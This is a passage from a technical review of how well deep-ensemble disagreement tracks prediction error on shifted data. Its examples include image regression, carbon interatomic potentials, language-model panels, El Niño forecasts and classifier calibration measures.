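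Training randomness was the larger component every time. Changing the data added 0.21 times as much as training randomness on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 0.42 times as much on news articles, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.55 on a set of only 900 skin-lesion images. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced 83% to 94% of the training component and ranked inputs by it in nearly the same order.

These figures imply that a deep ensemble captures very roughly 54% to 78% of the combined disagreement. For small disagreements, mutual information is proportional to variance, and spread is the square root of variance, so the spread would be about 73% to 88% of what it should be. The lack of data variation could explain a ratio of 0.8, but a ratio of 0.1 needs another cause. Jain and Bates could not have identified bias as that cause, because their theory assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the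 truth exactly. They also compared the components on ordinary test data, and the balance between them may differ under a shift.

### A linear model that never sees altitude

A linear model illustrates how a deep ensemble's spread on inputs unlike its training data can come from differences in its members' initial weights. Suppose every weather station in the training set is at sea level, and a model predicts temperature as a weighted sum of several readings, one of which is altitude. Altitude is always zero in training, so its weight doesn't affect the training error, and gradient descent leaves each member's altitude weight at its initial value.

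Suppose those starting weights scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C per kilometre, while the air actually cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre. At a station 1 km up, a large ensemble has a spread of 1 °C and an error of 6.5 °C. At 2 km it has a spread of 2 °C and an error of 13 °C. The spread is larger at the higher station, where the error is also larger, but at both stations it is less than a sixth of the error. If the starting weights had been ten times as large, the ensemble would have been underconfident, even though the data and the error of the ensemble mean would have been the same.

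Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general result. A model with more weights than training examples predicts $x^\top w$, and the labels contain no noise. Every step of gradient descent changes the weights by some combination of the training inputs, so it cannot alter any component of $w$ perpendicular to all of them. Split a new input into a part $x_\parallel$ that is a combination of training inputs and a perpendicular remainder $x_\perp$. If the true weights are $w^*$ and member $i$ started from $w_i$, its prediction after training is

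$$x_\parallel^\top w^*+x_\perp^\top w_i.$$

The first term is correct and common to all members. The second is left over from the starting weights. If these are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$, then

$$\text{spread}=\alpha\,\lVert x_\perp\rVert.$$

The mean of a large ensemble is $x_\parallel^\top w^*$, so its error is $-x_\perp^\top w^*$. If the true weights are also random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the root-mean-square error at $x$ is $\tau\lVert x_\perp\rVert$. Spread and error therefore grow together as inputs move away from the training data, and the ratio of spread to error is $\alpha/\tau$ everywhere. This means the spread can rank inputs perfectly by expected error even though its scale depends on $\alpha$, which the engineer chose before training.

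The correlation formula gives the same answer. The shared error is $-x_\perp^\top w^*$ and the individual error is $x_\perp^\top w_i$, so $\rho=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\alpha^2)=1/(1+R^2)$, where $R=\alpha/\tau$. When $\alpha=\tau$, the correlation is one half, because the true weights have the same distribution as the starting weights.

Young checked the variance formula on a model with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using ensembles of 256 members and starting scales from about 0.03 to 10. The median discrepancy was 1.9%. The spread agreed with the true uncertainty only where the two scales happened to match.

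Young concludes that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. This follows from the formula for the size of the spread, but it is too strong for ranking, since $\lVert x_\perp\rVert$ appears in both the spread and the typical error. The result also counts against Jiménez and colleagues' advice to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, because the estimate is too high when $\alpha$ is larger than $\tau$.

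The good ranking depends on the true weights having the same scale in every direction. If a station's catalogue number were also constant in the training data, the members would disagree as much about a new catalogue number as about a new altitude, although only altitude affects temperature. The spread also does not change when the inputs stay within directions that vary in the training data but their relation to the outcome changes. Then $x_\perp$ is zero and all members agree, but the error can be any size.

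Real networks also differ from the linear model because they are nonlinear, and engineers often stop training early or add weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. In the linear model, weight decay would eventually shrink the leftover altitude weights to zero, so all members would reach the same solution and the spread would vanish while the altitude error remained. Osband and colleagues (2018), whom Young cites, showed a way to avoid arbitrary scales. Members become proper samples of the uncertainty if their starting weights come from a suitable prior distribution and training stays anchored to those weights, but ordinary deep ensembles meet neither condition.

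Young proves a similar collapse for networks whose training has a single best solution. In the experiment, a hidden coin flip set the probability of a "yes" answer to either 90% or 10%, and the networks' inputs contained no information about the flip. Eight small networks trained on many such problems, each with a new flip. The best prediction they could make was 50%, and all eight converged on it. Their disagreement, measured as mutual information, fell from 0.231 after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the real uncertainty due to the coin stayed at 0.368. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated here, but the members' agreement doesn't show that someone who knew the result of the flip could predict much better.

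### Members built to be alike

Some ensembles lack individual error because their members have little room to differ. BatchEnsemble is a method that fits several members into one network. Each layer has a single table of weights $W$, and member $i$ uses

$$W_i=W\circ r_is_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are short lists of multipliers belonging to that member. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, all members use the same million weights, and each adds just 2,000 numbers of its own.

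*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with an ordinary deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. On the most severely corrupted pictures, disagreement between members (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all give the same probabilities) was 0.176 for the deep ensemble and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.206 for the deep ensemble, 0.308 for BatchEnsemble and 0.323 for a single network. BatchEnsemble therefore gained very little from having several members. The deep ensemble was still far from calibrated, even with 22 times as much disagreement.

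In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the weights of different BatchEnsemble members pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Zamyatin and colleagues used modest networks and short training, and they note that the method's inventors reported stronger results with larger networks and longer training. The inventors did not measure disagreement, so it is unclear whether their members differed more or the network was just better. The same concern applies to other designs, such as the robot simulator whose heads share a trunk and reward models (networks that score a language model's answers) that share pretraining.

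Networks with separate weights may also come to agree as they grow. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation for this effect, which he first noticed in 2021. If each member is the average of $M$ networks, the variance between members falls from $V$ to $V/M$, and the disagreement vanishes as $M$ increases. Kirsch suggests that a very wide network may behave like such an average internally. The members of an ensemble of wide networks would then agree because each had already averaged away its individual error.

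His experiment with networks trained on handwritten digits is consistent with this. On pictures of clothing, mean disagreement fell by about half, from 0.228 for the narrowest networks to 0.110 for networks 32 times as wide, while accuracy on digits hardly changed. Disagreement still became slightly better at separating clothing from digits, as the chance that a clothing picture produced more disagreement than a digit rose from 82.4% for the narrowest networks to 84.8% for the widest.

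Kirsch also draws what he calls a speculative connection between the effect and a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says every starting point leads to the same predictions. This connection is hard to reconcile with Young's linear model, where differences in the starting weights survive outside the training data however many weights there are. In Kirsch's own results, disagreement about clothing levelled off, at 0.114 for 64 times the original width and 0.110 for 128 times. It seems to settle above zero rather than keep falling, although this is only one kind of network on one dataset.

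### Panels of language models

A panel of language models from different companies may still have these problems. Its members have different weights, architectures and training procedures, but they learn from overlapping text and are trained towards similar behaviour. Two studies from 2026 measured how different such models are.

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, used a task that left room for disagreement. An experienced psychotherapist wrote fifteen fictional cases, and sixteen models from ten families each interpreted every case thirty times. Each model could choose among ten therapeutic frameworks and had no access to the other models' answers. After discarding faulty outputs, the team had 7,082 interpretations.

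The team used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then calculated the similarity of every pair. From each run's sixteen-by-sixteen table of similarities, they computed the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct texts. The score is $e$ raised to the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, after they are scaled to add up to one. It ranges from 1 for sixteen identical texts to 16 for sixteen completely dissimilar ones. The average was 1.69, and no run exceeded 1.91.

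The absolute score depends on the embedding model, and texts about one case in one prescribed format will inevitably look similar, so a comparison with a single model is more informative. Sixteen answers from the same model scored 1.43 on average, so replacing fifteen of them with answers from other models added only about a quarter of a voice. The researchers added this baseline after seeing the main results, and they note that it somewhat exaggerates one model's variety because its answers came from prompts that listed the frameworks in different orders.

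Cases written to allow several readings produced no more variety than the others. Only the therapist judged how open each case was, so either the measure of variety or the therapist's labels could be at fault. Since the cases have no correct interpretation, the study shows that the models are alike but not that they are wrong. For evidence about errors, it cites Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues (both 2025), who found that the more accurate language models are, the more their errors correlate, even across providers.

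The study also shows that how much a member diverges from the rest of the panel depends on the other members. GPT-4o gave the most divergent answer in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three models, but in only 20% of runs in the panel of sixteen.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models from four families answer 60 opinion-survey questions with known results, as if they were randomly chosen residents of each of twelve countries. Each model's repeated answers gave its estimate of the share of people choosing an option, and the panel's estimate was the average of the six. Zerhoudi compared the panel's estimates with the real survey results for levels (the share in one country) and contrasts (the difference in share between two countries). An estimate counted as invalid if it was more than ten percentage points off even after allowing for sampling error, and cases too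 uncertain to decide were set aside.

Disagreement among the models identified invalid contrasts better than invalid levels. The models disagreed more on an invalid contrast than on a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for levels. Zerhoudi attributes this to subtraction, which cancels shared error. If all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both Japan and Kenya, the error makes both levels wrong without causing any disagreement, but the difference between the countries is still right.

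The errors partly support this. Of the total error variance, 58% was common to all six models, and 65% of that common part was also the same in every country. A contrast between two countries removes the constant part and doubles the variance of the rest, because both countries contribute to it. The typical error of the panel's average should therefore be about 0.85 times as large for contrasts as for levels. The mean absolute error was 0.199 for levels and 0.166 for contrasts, a ratio of 0.83.

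Overall, the six models disagreed about as much as their errors implied, so a shared fraction of 58% does not make this panel overconfident. Zerhoudi counts the entire error of the six-model average as shared, including the $V/6$ that more models would remove. By that definition, a calibrated panel of $n$ models has a shared fraction of $(n+1)/2n$, which is also 58% for six models. The models were very inaccurate, though, and 63.7% of the contrasts with a clear verdict were invalid.

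Zerhoudi tested the explanation further by estimating each question's constant error from seven countries and subtracting it from the levels in the other five. The mean absolute error dropped from 0.194 to 0.129, whereas corrections taken from unrelated questions increased it. This is good evidence that the constant error exists and carries over between countries. But removing it did not make disagreement a better guide to the remaining errors (the figure went from 72% to 71%), which suggests that the constant error is not the main reason disagreement works poorly for levels.

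Part of the advantage may come from the mix of answer options. When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the panel chose most often for each question, the figures fell to 61% for contrasts and 35% for levels. The figure for levels is worse than chance, so the models tended to agree more on these answers when they were wrong. Contrasts still did better than levels, but much of the original performance probably came from distinguishing popular options from those that hardly anyone picks, for which the models' and people's shares are all small.

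## Numerical predictions on shifted data: coverage and standardised errors

An ensemble's error usually grows on data unlike its training data, and its predicted uncertainty has to grow by the same factor to stay calibrated. Of the measures researchers use to test this, coverage and standardised errors depend only on the size of the errors relative to the predicted uncertainty. The negative log-likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score also depend on the absolute size of the errors, so they can worsen even when the uncertainty is exactly right.

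### What each measure responds to

For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the 90% interval extends $1.645\sigma$ on either side of $\mu$, and the standardised error is $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$. A forecaster can do well on both coverage and standardised error without being accurate. For example, someone who predicts the long-run average temperature every day, with its long-run standard deviation as the uncertainty, will do well on both but provide no information specific to the next day. Studies therefore often report the average width of the intervals alongside their coverage.

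The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. For a Gaussian forecast it is the training loss of a deep ensemble's members plus a constant, $\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step from zero to one at the outcome:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\big)^2dx=\sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

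The right-hand side is the Gaussian case, where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution and density. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast with no uncertainty it equals the absolute error. Lower is better for both scores. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution.

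Suppose ten temperature forecasts each have a stated standard deviation of 1 °C, and their absolute errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 °C. These forecasts are close to calibrated. The table shows the effect of tripling every error, first with the stated standard deviation unchanged and then with it tripled too.

| Measure | Original forecasts | Errors tripled, uncertainty fixed | Errors and uncertainty tripled |
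|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Width of 90% interval | 3.3 °C | 3.3 °C | 9.9 °C |
| Coverage of 90% interval | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Mean squared standardised error | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.42 | 5.40 | 2.52 |
| CRPS | 0.57 °C | 2.00 °C | 1.71 °C |

Coverage and standardised errors return to their original values once the uncertainty grows to match the error. The negative log-likelihood and the CRPS remain higher than before the shift because the forecasts are still less accurate. These two scores also weight accuracy and calibration differently. With correct uncertainty, 28% of the increase in the negative log-likelihood would remain, compared with about 80% of the increase in the CRPS. A large rise in CRPS on shifted data is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

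The negative log-likelihood is more sensitive to overconfidence, but a few large misses can dominate it because it squares the standardised error. In the overconfident case, the worst of the ten forecasts accounts for 40% of the sum of squares. The score's value also depends on the units. Switching to degrees Fahrenheit would add $\log 1.8$, or 0.59, to every entry in its row, even though the forecasts would be equivalent.

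### Coverage in an image-regression benchmark

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, compared ten methods on twelve datasets. The networks predicted a single number from a small image, such as the number of cells in a synthetic microscope picture, the angle of a chair, the volume of a heart chamber or the number of pixels showing a skin lesion. Two datasets have no shift and serve as baselines. Four are shifted versions of these that leave part of the range of target values out of training, and the other six come from real images.

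Each method had to produce intervals with 90% coverage. Before the test, the researchers adjusted the ends of every method's intervals by a constant so that exactly 90% of the true values for unshifted validation images fell inside. The results therefore show whether calibration on unshifted data carries over to shifted data, but not whether the spread was right before the adjustment.

The table gives test coverage for three methods. Fixed-width intervals come from a single network, and their half-width is the 90th percentile of its absolute errors on the validation images. The plain ensemble uses the disagreement among five networks. In the other five-network ensemble, each network also predicts a noise variance.

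| Dataset | Difference between training and test images | Fixed width | Ensemble | Ensemble with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | None | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| ChairAngle | None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Cells-Tails | Training counts 50–150, test counts 1–200 | 55% | 50% | 59% |
| Cells-Gap | Counts 50–150 missing from training | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | Training angles 15–75°, test angles 0–90° | 62% | 61% | 62% |
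| ChairAngle-Gap | Angles 30–60° missing from training | 66% | 75% | 73% |
| AssetWealth | Different African countries | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| VentricularVolume | Contracted hearts, then filled hearts | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| BrainTumourPixels | Different scans, split at random | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| SkinLesionPixels | Austria, then Australia | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Different hospitals and staining | 84% | 81% | 55% |
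| AerialBuildingPixels | Two American cities, then rural Austria | 64% | 77% | 81% |

Every method was well calibrated on the two baselines, but none of these three reached 90% coverage on any other dataset. Gustafsson and colleagues also built two series of datasets in which the shift increased in steps, and coverage fell as the shift grew. Among the real images, coverage fell short by the least on the brain scans, which come from one collection split at random, and on the satellite images of African countries, where the shift is probably mild.

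The fixed-width intervals are an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods with a mathematical guarantee. If the calibration and test images are exchangeable, the intervals will contain at least 90% of true values on average. This assumption is about two sets of images, whereas the derivation of the implied spread assumed that the truth and the ensemble members were exchangeable. Changing the hospital or the country makes the calibration and test images no longer exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply. Because the intervals have constant width, their coverage drops whenever the network's errors grow.

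Unlike fixed intervals, an ensemble's intervals can vary in width with the input. On the heart images, the plain ensemble's intervals were narrower than the fixed ones on validation data (42 against 47 on average, in the dataset's units of volume), but they covered 71% of the shifted cases, compared with 60% for the fixed ones. The ensemble mean was also more accurate than the single network on validation images, so greater disagreement among the ensemble's members may explain only part of the improvement in coverage.

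Adding a learned noise variance helped on most shifted datasets but did serious harm on one, the tissue images. Coverage there fell from 81% for the plain ensemble to 55%, even though the intervals with the noise term were 30% wider on validation images. Coverage was also low for a single network with a noise term (59%) and for one trained to predict quantiles (68%). Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this result. All three weak methods learned the scale of the noise from the training images, so they may have predicted too little noise for slides with unfamiliar staining.

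### Which images lose their coverage

The 62% coverage on ChairAngle-Tails combines high coverage on familiar images with very low coverage on unfamiliar ones, although the same figure could arise if every interval were about half as wide as it should be. In another experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues compared each test image's internal representation in the network with those of the training images, and made the ensemble withhold its prediction when the image looked unfamiliar. The ensemble still made predictions for 65% of the images, close to the two thirds whose angles lie inside the training range, and coverage among them was 90%. For the overall figure to be 62%, coverage among the remaining images must have been about 8%.

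Doubling all the intervals would not fix this, because they averaged 0.8° wide on validation images and the test angles lie up to 15° outside the training range. A network trained only on angles up to 75° may well keep its predictions near 75° when the true angle is larger, and all five members can make this same error.

In a second version of the experiment, the ensemble withheld its prediction whenever the spread exceeded a level that only 5% of validation images had exceeded. The fraction of test images above that level shows how often the spread responded to the shift. The coverage among these high-spread images can be calculated from the overall coverage and the coverage of the images the ensemble still made predictions for, apart from small differences due to averaging over five runs. These figures are for the ensemble with the noise term.

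| Dataset | Images with unusually high spread | Coverage among them | Coverage among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Gap | 9% | 96% | 68% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 23% | 16% | 75% |
| VentricularVolume | 31% | 87% | 76% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 22% | 84% | 82% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 5% | 43% | 56% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 43% | 78% | 84% |

On Cells-Gap, the ensemble's spread rarely rose, although roughly half the test images have counts that were missing from training. When it did rise, the intervals nearly always contained the true count. The same failure was milder on the heart images. Nearly a third of them had unusually high spread, and coverage on these was just short of the nominal level, so most of the shortfall in coverage comes from images on which the ensemble members agreed as closely as usual.

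On ChairAngle-Tails and the aerial images, by contrast, members often disagreed more than on familiar images, but not by enough, and coverage was lower among the high-spread images than among the rest. On the tissue images the shift did not change the spread, since unshifted images would also give 5%. Withholding predictions when the spread is high therefore makes little difference on most of these datasets, and on the heart images it lowers coverage from 80% to 76%.

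Checking for unfamiliar internal representations worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets but brought only small improvements on the real ones. On the heart images, it rejected 35% of cases, and coverage among the remaining cases stayed at 80%. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of what familiar inputs look like.

### Carbon potentials under compression

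The image benchmark compares shifted data with unshifted data but shows little about what happens as an input moves steadily further away. Kurniawan and colleagues could track this directly, because a crystal's size can change by any amount and a quantum-mechanical calculation gives the correct energy at each size. They built interatomic potentials for carbon from 4,788 arrangements of atoms in diamond, graphite, and single-layer and double-layer graphene. Each potential represents an atom's surroundings as a list of numbers, passes the list through a network with three hidden layers of 128 units to get the atom's energy, and adds up the energies of all the atoms.

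They compared four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each: bootstrap, dropout, random initialisation and snapshot. They used the uncalibrated spread as the uncertainty. On held-out arrangements from the original dataset, all four were accurate, with RMSEs between 6 and 9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Their average spread was broadly similar to their mean absolute error, though the bootstrap ensemble was clearly overconfident about forces. This test would not have warned a user about the later results on shifted data.

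The first shifted test was the cold curve, which gives the energy per atom at absolute zero as the crystal is stretched or squeezed. Its lowest point gives the crystal's natural size, and its curvature there shows how strongly the crystal resists deformation. The researchers varied the spacing of the atoms by up to 10% in each direction. Near the natural size, the correct energies for graphene and graphite were within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean. Further from that size, the error grew, and in many cases the spread did not grow fast enough to match.

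The results for diamond were much worse. Most of the correct energies fell outside the one-standard-deviation band, and the predicted curve flattened as the diamond was stretched, when it should have risen. The ensemble members still agreed closely with one another.

The second test used phonons, the vibrations of a crystal lattice, which affect properties such as heat conduction. Their frequencies depend on how the forces change when atoms move slightly, so they test the curvature of the energy rather than its value. For graphene and graphite, most predicted frequencies were within the uncertainty bands. For diamond, the ensembles underestimated some frequencies and gave noisy results for others. The diamond bands were wide but still missed the correct values.

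Kurniawan and colleagues then plotted error and spread against distance from the training data. The spread rose modestly as the potentials began to extrapolate, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept increasing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three crystals, although for graphene and graphite it became visible only when the researchers extended the range to 20%. A high spread could therefore indicate that extrapolation had begun, but not how far it had gone. Where the spread fell, a user relying on it would have concluded that the predictions were improving.

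### How a network extrapolates

To check that these tests involve extrapolation, the researchers reduced the description of each atom's surroundings to two combined coordinates that capture 98% of the variance in the training data. Strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the cloud of training points, and the diamond test points hardly overlapped with it. This explains why the errors were large, but not why the ensemble's spread was small.

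Their first explanation for the spread concerns the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. These networks use the hyperbolic tangent, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. If all the units in the last hidden layer are near these limits, member $i$'s energy for an atom is approximately

$$E_i\approx b_i+\sum_k w_{ik}h_{ik},\qquad h_{ik}=\pm1,$$

where $w_{ik}$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constant of its output layer. Moving the input further in the same direction then hardly changes the prediction. Each member settles at its own constant, so the spread between members also stops changing, however steeply the true energy rises. The linear model in the previous section behaves differently, because its spread grows in proportion to distance without any limit.

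The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. When graphene was compressed by nearly 20%, the bootstrap ensemble's spread was low and the last hidden units were close to their limits. At a milder compression, the spread was higher and the units' outputs varied more. But the units were also at their limits near graphene's natural size, well within the training data, so saturation is not specific to extrapolation. SchNet, a graph neural network trained on the same data, was also overconfident, and its spread levelled off in some cases. Its usual activation function has no upper limit, so saturation is less convincing as a complete explanation.

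The researchers also suggest that the members may have too little information far from the data to differ meaningfully, but this describes the result more than it explains it. They call their findings inconclusive and recommend testing other activation functions.

Raising the dropout fraction above its original 10% to increase the variety among members widened the bands for stretched diamond, but hardly changed the error or the spread for compressed diamond. At 80% dropout, the networks could no longer learn the relevant features and predicted nearly flat energy curves.

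### Newer tests of atomistic potentials

More recent potentials learn from far larger and more varied datasets, which might make extrapolation rarer. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, added uncertainty estimators to two such potentials and kept the potentials' own weights fixed. Some estimators were shallow ensembles of 16, 32 or 64 output heads, and others used a predicted variance or the distance to familiar examples. They trained the estimators on up to about ten million inorganic structures and tested them on seven datasets of adsorption energies, which measure how strongly a molecule binds to a surface.

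They measured calibration at all confidence levels together. If $C(\alpha)$ is the coverage of intervals with stated confidence $\alpha$, the miscalibration area is

$$\int_0^1|C(\alpha)-\alpha|\,d\alpha,$$

which is zero for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. For Gaussian errors with a constant spread–error ratio $R$, it works out as

$$\left|\frac{1}{2}-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan R\right|.$$

On familiar materials, the shallow ensembles had areas between 0.005 and 0.086 after calibration. On the adsorption datasets, some estimators had average areas above 0.35. If this were all overconfidence, the ratio of the spread to the spread that the errors imply would be about 0.24 or less. But the area has no sign, so a spread more than four times too large would give the same value.

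Part of the deterioration may come from the change of task. An adsorption energy is the energy of the surface with the molecule attached, minus the energies of the bare surface and the free molecule. Schmid and colleagues combined the uncertainties of these three energies by assuming that two structures' errors are correlated according to the atoms they share. For a surface of 100 atoms and a molecule of 10, the assumed correlation between the errors for the surface with and without the molecule is $100/\sqrt{100\times110}$, or 0.95. If each energy has an uncertainty of $\sigma$, the uncertainty of their difference is then $0.31\sigma$, compared with $1.41\sigma$ if the errors were independent. An assumed correlation that is too high would therefore make the stated uncertainty much too small, even if the estimates for the separate structures were right.

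Ensemble spread can also track error poorly without a deliberate shift. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested four independently trained potentials on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.229, where 1 would mean that ordering the molecules by spread also ordered them by error. The test molecules were new to the potentials but not chosen to be unlike the training data, so a poor result on shifted data is not necessarily due to the shift.

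### When disagreement rises with the error

Disagreement was more useful in a study of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 networks on climate simulations of 1850 to 1949 and tested them on other simulations that ran to 2098 under a high-emissions scenario. The networks used three months of ocean temperature, ocean heat and wind data to predict the state of the Pacific over the next two years. For each month, they gave probabilities for four classes, ranging from La Niña, the cool phase, to El Niño, rather than predicting a number directly.

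McAfee and Barnes measured disagreement as the variance of the predicted probabilities across networks, summed over the four classes. They found that this variance was a robust indicator of growing error as the climate changed, but that the average uncertainty in the individual networks' predictions, which is meant to measure how unpredictable the Pacific is, became less reliable.

This study is an easier case than compressed carbon, partly because McAfee and Barnes subtracted the average over all simulations from every month's data. This removed the general warming, so the networks were tested only on a change in the variability around it. The errors were also bounded. McAfee and Barnes scored forecasts with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome (one for the class that occurred, zero for the others). This score can't exceed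 2, while the energy error of a compressed crystal has no such limit.

There is also a mathematical reason why rising disagreement deserves attention. In the Brier score, the disagreement is exactly the amount by which the ensemble beats its average member. The same relation holds for numerical predictions with squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y)^2=(\bar{x}-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

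The last term is the squared spread with $n$ as the divisor. The members' average squared error can't be smaller than this, because members that are far from one another can't all be close to the truth. It can be larger by any amount, since $(\bar{x}-y)^2$ can be any size. When spread rises on new data, the members have almost certainly become less accurate. When it stays flat, as on the tissue images, or falls, as for compressed carbon, we can't tell from the spread how the error has changed.

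An ensemble whose spread rises on shifted data is still overconfident if the spread rises less than its errors imply. A model of tokamaks, machines that confine a ring of hot plasma with magnetic fields, shows the size of the problem. A vertically stretched plasma can become unstable and drift towards the wall, and the control system needs to know how quickly the instability grows. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce the growth rates from a physics code that takes about three minutes per case. Their data came from experiments on the Alcator C-Mod tokamak and simulations of another, SPARC.

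On SPARC cases chosen to test transfer between the machines, a network trained on data from both had a mean absolute error of 8.1 per second, compared with 18.7 per second for a network trained only on C-Mod data. In the full SPARC test, the jointly trained network's largest errors were for strongly stretched plasmas with a small gap to the wall. These cases also stood out in the uncertainty analysis, and Kumar and colleagues suggest treating them as candidates for a fallback calculation.

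If error grows 2.3-fold, as it does between these two networks, a calibrated ensemble's intervals should become 2.3 times as wide. Suppose they became only 1.5 times as wide. The widening would be easy to see and would correctly suggest that something had changed, but with Gaussian errors the 90% intervals would contain only about 71% of the true values.

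## Classifiers on shifted data: disagreement and calibration error

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so its error on a single input has no magnitude to compare with the ensemble's spread. Researchers instead compare the members' disagreement rate with their error rate, or the ensemble's confidence with its accuracy.

### Disagreement about labels and about probabilities

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the fraction of inputs on which two members choose different labels. It ignores how sure the members are. Most networks give every class $k$ a probability $p_k$, and the ensemble's prediction $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities over the members. One way to measure disagreement about probabilities is to add up their variance over all classes, as the El Niño study did. Another uses the entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one class has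 all the probability and highest when every class has the same amount. The measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$H(\bar{p})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

This gap equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the mutual information in the studies above. Researchers usually interpret the entropy of the average prediction as total uncertainty, the average entropy as noise in the outcome, and the gap as epistemic uncertainty.

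Three invented pairs of members, choosing between "cat" and "dog", show what each measure responds to.

| Probability of "cat" from each member | Different labels? | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 | No | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 | No | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

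The average prediction is close to even for both of the top two pairs, but in one pair both members predict close to even, while in the other they confidently predict opposite labels. Only the measures of disagreement distinguish these two pairs. The members of the bottom pair always predict the same label, but with different probabilities.

Whether disagreement is measured by variance or entropy seems to matter little. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) compared the entropy gap with the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability. For deep ensembles and Bayesian networks, the two measures ranked test inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. The same study's single-cell results show that measuring disagreement between labels rather than probabilities can make a large difference.

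### Calibration error and the Brier score

A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the inputs for which its confidence is 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences in proportion to the number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{N_s}{N}\,\lvert\text{accuracy}_s-\text{confidence}_s\rvert.$$

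Suppose an ensemble makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 65% | 10 points | 0.020 |
| 300 | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 0.015 |
| 500 | 95% | 83% | 12 points | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.095. It does not show the direction of the error, and here the ensemble is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others. The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Across all 1,000 predictions, average confidence is 81% and accuracy is 75.5%, so a single bin would give an ECE of 0.055.

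A classifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score, the sum of squared differences that McAfee and Barnes used for El Niño, would be a poor 0.9. But like other proper scoring rules, the Brier score can get worse on shifted data just because accuracy has fallen. Some studies also divide the score by the number of classes, which would turn 0.9 into 0.09.

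### When disagreement equals the test error

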